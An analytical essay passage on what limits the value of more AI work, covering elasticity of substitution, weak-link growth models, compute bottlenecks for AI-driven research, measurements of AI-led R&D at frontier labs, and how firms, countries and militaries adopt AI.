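Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. The maintainers of 680 open-source projects had together released fixes for fewer than half as many flaws found by Anthropic since its programme began as Microsoft fixed in that one month.

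Other large companies are also fixing flaws faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic's public ledger leaves out what its partners fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), although an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a widely used program.

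These companies own the code they repair. They employ people who know it, can order them to prioritize repairs, and already have systems for testing and distributing updates. A volunteer who receives a correct report from Anthropic may have none of this.

Well-prepared reports may make up for some of the difference. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberschutz checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It sent each project an average of 8 reports, compared with Anthropic's 7.5, so its much higher share of fixes is not due to sending fewer reports per project. Its projects may have been easier to repair, or its reports may have been older. But if careful checking is the reason, Anthropic should use more of its compute to check findings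 and less to produce new ones.

A released fix protects only the computers that install it, and Anthropic does not count installations. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that vulnerabilities attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. That is half of the six-month lead over open-weight models, and finding the flaw and writing the fix take additional time.

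## How scarce inputs limit the value of more AI work

If Anthropic sent curl's maintainers ten times as many bug reports, curl would not become ten times safer, because the maintainers already have trouble keeping up. Making software secure requires both finding flaws and fixing them, and doing more of one helps little if the other doesn't increase. AI research may have a similar limit, since a million extra AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

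### Two inputs and a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work and firms respond by using 0.5% more AI work per hour of human work, σ is 0.5. If they use 2% more, σ is 2. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Let A be the amount of AI work and B the amount of whatever it needs alongside it, such as human review. With equal weights and σ = 0.5,

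output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

When A and B are both 1, output is 1. Raising A to 100 gives 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. However large A becomes, output can't pass 2 unless B grows too. (With B at 1, this is Amdahl's law for a project that is half sequential.)

When the inputs substitute easily, as at σ = 2, the formula becomes

output = (0.5 × √A + 0.5 × √B)²

and the same hundredfold increase in A raises output about 30 times.

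| AI work (A), with B at 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The scarce input sets a ceiling on output only when σ is below 1. This ceiling is hard to detect early because doubling AI work raises output by 33% to 46% in all three cases, so a company can't tell from a gain of that size whether the gains will soon stop.

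### Weak links in a whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to AI. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often end up as a smaller share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", and even a very large gain elsewhere has little effect. Charles Jones, one of the three, often points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

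Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. In their model, an economy's output combines many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, and σ between tasks is 0.3. Every task is then a weak link, a necessary step whose scarcity limits the whole. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

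(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that all the work someone could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Automating that work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only about 19% (they give 18%).

That second result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also excludes any work that displaced office workers could do on the remaining tasks. In the two-input example, if the displaced workers moved to those tasks and doubled B, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found across 65 American industries that the drag from slow industries stays small if workers and capital can move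 freely between industries, or if customers readily switch their spending.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. In their slower scenario, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

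In the faster scenario, all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model has stopped being realistic. The scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the economy's actual rate, so its dates are probably too early.

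The historical figures behind both scenarios are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Removing the weak links

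Optimists about AI reply that the remaining tasks won't stay out of reach. Each one that machines learn to do is one weak link fewer, and AI can help with automating the next. Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how much the last few tasks matter:

| Share of GDP with infinite automation | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
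| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times | 1,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten, as much as the first 90% did. Slow growth early in automation is therefore weak evidence about growth later on.

Jones and Tonetti accept much of this, since growth explodes in their model once the last weak links are gone. The disagreement is mostly about when growth will speed up. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will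 speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one of them.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Such tasks would hold back a national economy, but an AI laboratory needs none of them to train a better model. Most of its work happens on computers, so people could stop being a bottleneck there much sooner. The laboratory would still need chips, and the researchers AI had replaced couldn't substitute for them.

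### Experiments need chips

Researchers improve AI partly by having ideas and partly by testing them. A test may mean training one model with a proposed change and another without it, and both runs take computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the process with an equation much like Jones's for new ideas:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × Q^φ × F(K, L)^λ

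Q is the quality of the algorithms, K the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. F combines K and L with an elasticity of σ, θ is a constant, and φ and λ have the same roles as in Jones's equation. L includes both human and AI researchers. The number of AI researchers depends on Q, because better algorithms let more instances run on the same chips.

This creates a feedback loop in which better algorithms provide more AI researchers, who find better algorithms, without any new chips. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating as long as φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think possible. If σ is below 1, experiments limit progress however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without end only if φ were greater than 1, meaning that discoveries got easier so fast that a fixed human staff could sustain that acceleration without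 AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

One estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more research compute per employee. The estimate was 2.58, a large response. If this is right, experiments and researchers are good substitutes, perhaps because careful researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

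But experiments also got bigger over those years, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, in which K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the left-and-right-shoes case.

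The argument from copying depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundred times as much research labour and no extra compute for experiments would multiply research effort by about 35 at σ = 2.58, but would leave it unchanged at σ = 0.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes, in effect, that the number of large experiments never changed, so they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first uses better data, but if the calculation had been set up properly, adding the size of the leading models should not have changed the result so much. Both estimates also count office staff as researchers and rely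 on job advertisements for some wages.

Theoretical work in 2026 has mostly made the question more precise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for the final training run as separate possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is closer to the optimists' reply, because it allows better AI to shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. But it covers only the replacement of human thinking and leaves out compute for experiments.

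A laboratory can also move chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, it does best by splitting its chips equally between the two, and doubling all its chips doubles its research effort. The ceiling applies to a laboratory that adds AI researchers without adding compute for experiments.

### How much extra labour doubles the pace

Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain among its staff from using Claude Mythos, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if people did research 40 times as fast, progress would much more than double. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress, and understands another group's forecasting model to imply that it would take about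 an eightfold one.

These guesses imply elasticities if we assume that progress is proportional to output in the two-input formula, with equal weights and fixed compute. Anthropic's guess that doubling the pace of progress takes 40 times the labour implies a σ of about 0.5, and Redwood's guess of five times implies about 0.75. Both are below 1, so chips limit the pace however much labour is added. The limit is just over twice the original pace on Anthropic's estimate and about eight times on Redwood's.

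Later in the year, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main result was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

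This estimate warrants caution. Including other developers' models reduces it to 1.4, and other analytical choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. It applies to well-specified tasks, which may be easier to improve on than ordinary work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

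METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully automating its own development. The measured speed-up supports that conclusion less than it appears to. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7 times. In the two-input formula, an increase of that size requires roughly six times the labour at σ = 0.5 and a little over three times at σ = 0.75. Without knowing how much Claude added to Anthropic's research labour, nobody can tell whether the company is close to a ceiling of 2 or far below a ceiling of 8. Another doubling in 2027 without a matching increase in chips would be much more informative.

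Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the current trend leads to an AI system that can develop its own successor, "given enough compute". In the most extreme of its three scenarios, only compute limits the pace of AI development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### Progress reports from two laboratories

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each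 kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

"Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, though AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Claude rated its own contribution, which may have biased the result. But that bias alone can't explain the rise from under 1%, unless the ratings became much more generous in six months.

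If AI leads 26% of the work, research may speed up by much less than 26% if the remaining tasks are weak links that hold it back. It may also speed up by more than 26%, because people can spend the time they save on those tasks.

In its October safety report for the model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind said it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

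Ordinary software companies show a similar pattern. A study of more than 700 of them found that coding agents increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the companies released, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The extra code had to wait for human review, which had become the bottleneck. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the same study, adds that requests for review nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer.

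The 88% and the 26% are not directly comparable. Google counted changes to code, while Anthropic counted many kinds of research task. Google might also classify a task that Claude led under supervision as one that a human steered. Google's figure therefore doesn't show that Google was behind Anthropic in automating research.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing that work alone. AI could have become more useful between the two statements. It could also have helped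 Google release models more often without increasing each year's total improvement, which would fit both the interview and the steady index.

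## How organisations and countries put better models to use

Laboratories can release better models more often without their customers getting more done. The sixth premise of the argument from copying is that the rest of the economy or army can use the output, and some organisations are much better at this than others. Microsoft fixed a large number of reported bugs within weeks, while many volunteer projects could not do the same.

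Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. How quickly an organisation adopts a technology depends on its absorptive capacity, a term Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in a 1990 article for the ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability comes mainly from what the organisation already knows, so two firms can buy the same machine and get very different results.

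Getting access to a model is easier than using it productively. A law firm can open 500 accounts in an afternoon. To use the model productively, it has to review more contracts for the same salaries or catch more of the mistakes in them. To do that, it may have to organise its old files and decide who is responsible for errors. It may also have to change how it charges, since a firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when the work takes fewer hours.

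### Forty years of electric factories

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the best-known study of this kind of delay. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath it, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use. At first, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, or used several motors to turn shorter shafts. This saved some power but left the rest of the factory unchanged.

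The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy structures to hold up the shafts, so builders could make them light and single-storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. One department could stop for repairs while the others kept going. But architects and engineers had to learn how to design these factories, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. Electrification was therefore fastest in industries that were building new factories anyway.

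In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David found that the growth of electric motors could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. Factories with new motors often had new buildings and layouts too, so the motors alone probably caused less than half.

### Why measured gains come late

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a technology like AI can seem to make firms less productive at first. Reorganising a firm takes labour and money, and national statistics mostly leave out what the firm gains in return.

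Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. Their firm buys an AI system and takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new way of working is worth 10 units, true productivity hasn't changed, but nobody records those 10 units as output. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, but part of that rise comes from the earlier investment, which was never counted. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

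The hidden investment that accompanied computers seems to have been large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson counted intangible investment related to hardware and software, and estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures by the end of 2017.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never pay off, because its early losses look the same as a temporary dip. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence that firms are reorganising, or a group of early adopters that has already passed through the dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) provides both for American manufacturing. Factories that took up industrial AI between 2017 and 2021 lost productivity in the short run, and the losses fell mostly on older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster.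 These were older kinds of AI, such as machine vision, so the size of the dip may be different for language models.

### Many users and small gains

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In the European Union's official survey, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure rose from about 10% to about 17% in late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods and services. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that about 70% of firms used AI. Official surveys include many small firms, which use AI less, and an executive may answer yes if a single employee uses a chatbot.

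Estimates of individual use are no more consistent. A survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in November 2025 found that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI. Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that the share was 28% in the second half of 2025.

More than 80% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

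Studies of particular jobs find much larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. The two results are compatible. If a firm gets a 15% gain on work that fills 5% of its hours, its overall productivity rises by about 0.75%, which few executives would notice in a normal year.

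AI laboratories' usage reports show what firms ask models to do, but don't measure how much the firms benefit. In a sample Anthropic described in September 2025, 77% of business use through its API involved giving Claude a whole task. Anthropic suspected that many firms could not yet supply the background information needed for harder tasks, because it was scattered across files or had never been written down. If so, those firms would have to reorganise their records before a better model could help them much.

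### Ding on inventors and adopters

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies this reasoning to countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, rather than to the one that dominates the newest industries, as an older theory holds. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving and have uses in most industries. To spread them, a country needs schools and training that produce many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

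Japan is one of his test cases. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and according to the older theory it should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread further and faster through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a discussion of Ding's book that ends with his reply. David Kang thinks Japan was too small to catch up and too reluctant to reform its economy. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its whole economy reached 71% of America's. But he puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of American income per person would make its economy only about 43% as large. The two figures can't rest on the same exchange rate. Kang's point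 about size is therefore stronger than the reply suggests, although it doesn't explain why American firms made better use of computers.

Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that a theory in which the payoff takes decades is of little use to politicians. He also says the theory leaves out politics, though adoption creates losers who will resist it. Ding replies that researchers can spot candidates early, for instance by counting the classes of patent in which a technology's vocabulary appears. He accepts that the political fights over training and education need more study.

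Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it invents new technologies well but adopts them badly. His cautionary example is the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Yet in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites a comparison across nine fields that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering new technologies and worst at adopting them.

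Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China had the same problem. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into measures of innovation and of diffusion. For example, he counted research spending by a country's top three firms as innovation, and links between businesses and universities as diffusion.

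| Country | Average world rank, innovation | Average world rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The United States also did worse on diffusion, but by 15 places compared with China's 33. Ding added that 159 American universities could train AI engineers to an average standard, compared with 29 in China. That comparison is weak evidence about ordinary engineers, because a university qualified if at least one staff member had published one paper at a leading AI conference. All these figures predate ChatGPT.

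### China's adoption drive

Newer figures show a much smaller gap:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI, late 2025 | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults |
| Organisations using AI, McKinsey survey | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The first row comes from China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, which reports that the number of Chinese users rose from 249 million to 602 million in a year. The Chinese percentage includes small children and the very old, so comparing the same age groups would bring the two countries even closer. The other rows are from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. China has several times as many factory workers as the United States, which explains a good part of its lead in robots.

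The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes the plan as an attempt to bring AI into six sectors and complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within about a decade. Because penetration targets measure use, officials can meet them by installing software that nobody needs.

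Open-weight models help China deploy AI because firms can adapt them freely. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring in more users. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, in a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, say China treats AI as an input to factories, robots and logistics. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment.

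Guo and Xu (2026) disagree in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, citing weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. A factory that already can't sell everything it makes gains little from a model that helps it make more.

Ding still holds his general view. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he calls the contest a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a strategy for the United States. His emphasis on adoption is still sound, but the 2020 rankings are too old to show who is ahead. The two countries now report similar rates of use, and none of these figures compares how much AI has raised their workers' output.

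### What armies have to change

Ding warned the senators that his argument was about economic growth and had less bearing on military power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

Nuclear weapons required enormous sums but little reorganisation, so for a long time only the richest powers had them. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to learn a new way of fighting. Most navies never tried to adopt them, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Suicide bombing is cheap, but successful older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because they would have had to change too much about how they worked. Al-Qaeda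 adopted it, having fewer established practices to change.

An established power can even lose ground by having too much old equipment. When the dreadnought, a much more powerful battleship, appeared in 1906, Germany gained on Britain partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon. Owners of working steam plants were in much the same position as Britain.

Cheap copying reduces the money an army needs for the model itself, but the army still has to pay for chips and reorganise to use the model well. On Horowitz's theory, this should favour armies that have few settled routines, or that must change their routines to survive, over rich armies that have been winning for decades.

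### Access and results in two armies

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, uses a fitness test to illustrate how much change demands of an organisation. The US Army began developing a replacement for its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and integration with other systems. He expects software to spread more easily than autonomous drones but to meet the same inertia. He thinks a war for survival would remove most of these barriers, but perhaps too late. He would keep some of them, because soldiers won't rely on a system that nobody has tested properly.

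The Pentagon has moved quickly to give its personnel access to AI models. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, although War on the Rocks notes that it left the method to later guidance. According to Fortune (2026), 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that by August the department's own platform had 1.7 million active users, over 42% of the department's personnel. The platform had opened 54 days after the order to build it.

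Those users had processed about 11 million documents in roughly half a year, which is six or seven each. Some surely used the platform for other things, such as building the 100,000 custom agents, but many probably tried it a few times and went back to their usual work. In June, Fortune described the quality of the results as an open question.

Better AI models have increased output at one step of the US military's targeting process. Steckler cites an official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military's Maven system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, which is 7% of what Maven could reportedly process. The comparison is rough, because commanders may have good reasons to reject a target, but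 processing targets even faster would presumably have changed little. Steckler adds that the faster strikes had not led to strategic success.

Militaries have long had to make a new tool work with everything around it. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to direct fighters towards German bombers. It raised the interception rate to about 90% when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. Radar had found the bombers, but the Royal Air Force also needed the rule and a chain of people to pass the results on quickly.

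Grossman and Goldman list common reasons why modern projects fail: the data is poor or missing when it is needed, the model never leaves the laboratory, or its users get too little training. They conclude that an army needs only a model good enough for the job, not the most advanced one, and note that smaller models found some of the same software flaws as Claude Mythos. This advice is reasonable for sorting intelligence reports but riskier against an opponent who is also improving, since only the newest models could break into the hardest British test network.

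Chinese military writers have reached similar conclusions about integration. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many discuss the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The writers want AI to combine information from different parts of the armed forces so that each step follows faster. The obstacles they identify include scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI.

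Wang and colleagues warn that such articles may not match what Chinese units actually do, but Americans make a similar complaint about data. Steckler quotes a naval technology official as saying that the US Navy captures "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. Copying the other country's model weights would not solve this problem for either military.

### Could AI workers spread faster than machines did?

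Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the whole process of inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them to take decades, as it did with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and institutions change, and that progress will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

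Wide adoption of AI does not necessarily mean heavy use. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had already used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues that this history applies to tools but would not apply to AI workers. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), he points out that a company staffed by AI could copy its best engineer or manager, along with everything that worker had learned there. It could also copy a whole team that already works well together, including the team's routines.

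This would change the J-curve as well. In the earlier example, the firm lost a tenth of its output because ten employees spent a year on reorganisation. If instances could do that job, the firm would spend inference compute on it and keep all 100 people in production.

In *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025), Patel adds that AI workers should be easier to hire than people. They can read a company's files in minutes, and an employer who has seen one instance do the job well knows what the next will be like. He therefore sees slow adoption mainly as a sign that models still lack important abilities. In June 2025 he had named one of these, the ability to learn on the job as an employee does, without which there is much less experience to copy.

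Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who discussed Ding's book with Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI might be unique in that its self-replication becomes the main driver of diffusion. Ding's published reply doesn't address this question.

So far, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than Patel's. AI use has grown quickly, while measured gains across whole firms remain small. But nearly all of that evidence concerns people using AI as a tool, where Patel would also expect slow progress. We can't infer from it what happens when an AI worker can hold a job by itself.

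Both sides should also expect some organisations to adopt better models slowly. A hospital has to satisfy its regulator and its patients however well its software copies routines, and any essential step that only people are allowed to perform will hold back the rest. Patel's case is therefore strongest for new firms, which have no old routines to convert and can take customers from older firms. Electric factories gained ground on steam-powered ones in the same way, but it took decades, partly because people had to construct each building.

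### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could study what slows adoption by starting with tasks that models have done cheaply and reliably for two years, such as transcribing meetings or answering routine customer questions. If most firms still do this work by hand, organisations are the obstacle. If adoption is patchy until a model becomes reliable and then rises steeply within months, the obstacle was that models lacked the necessary abilities.

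Data on the staff time needed for repeated installations would be even more informative. Suppose a supplier needs 100 staff-weeks to get an AI system working in its first hospital. The tenth hospital might need only five if copying routines works as Patel describes, but it might still need 80 if each hospital has different records and habits. Suppliers already have these figures, but few publish them.

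A third test is to compare firms founded since 2025 with older competitors that pay for the same models. If the new firms produce much more per employee and take over whole markets in two or three years, adoption no longer depends on old organisations changing. Researchers would need to include the new firms that failed. They would also need to count contractors and computing bills, because leaving these out can make a small staff look more productive than it is.

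## Drones, robots and weapons that must still be built

A new firm with no old routines can start using a better model within days if the work happens on a computer. If the work is moving boxes or attacking enemy vehicles, somebody also has to build a machine for the model to control, and each additional machine needs as much metal as the first. Drones and robots therefore bring back part of the tradeoff between quality and quantity that armies faced with tanks.

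### The airframe and the software

The cost of a drone has two parts. Each drone needs its own hardware, which costs H. The developer pays for the software once, at a cost of S, and can spread that over all N drones it builds:

cost per drone = H + S / N

Take an invented drone with a $500 airframe and $50 million of software:

| Drones built | Hardware per drone | Software per drone | Total per drone |
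|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $50 | $550 |
| 10,000,000 | $500 | $5 | $505 |

The software falls from 91% of the cost to 1%, but no production run brings the total below $500.

In a production run of a million drones, doubling the software budget adds 9% to the cost of each drone, while doubling the cost of the airframe adds 91%. A country that builds drones in large numbers should therefore get as much of their quality as it can from software. Tank designers could not do this, because a tank's quality depended mostly on its armour and guns.

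An army that wants to hit a thousand separate targets with one-way attack drones needs at least a thousand of them, however good the model that guides them, because each drone can be used only once. A data centre needs hardware too, but its chips can start a new task after finishing one.

Software can still improve existing drones. If 10,000 drones in a warehouse carry suitable cameras and computers, their owner can load better guidance software onto all of them for almost nothing.

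### Precise mass

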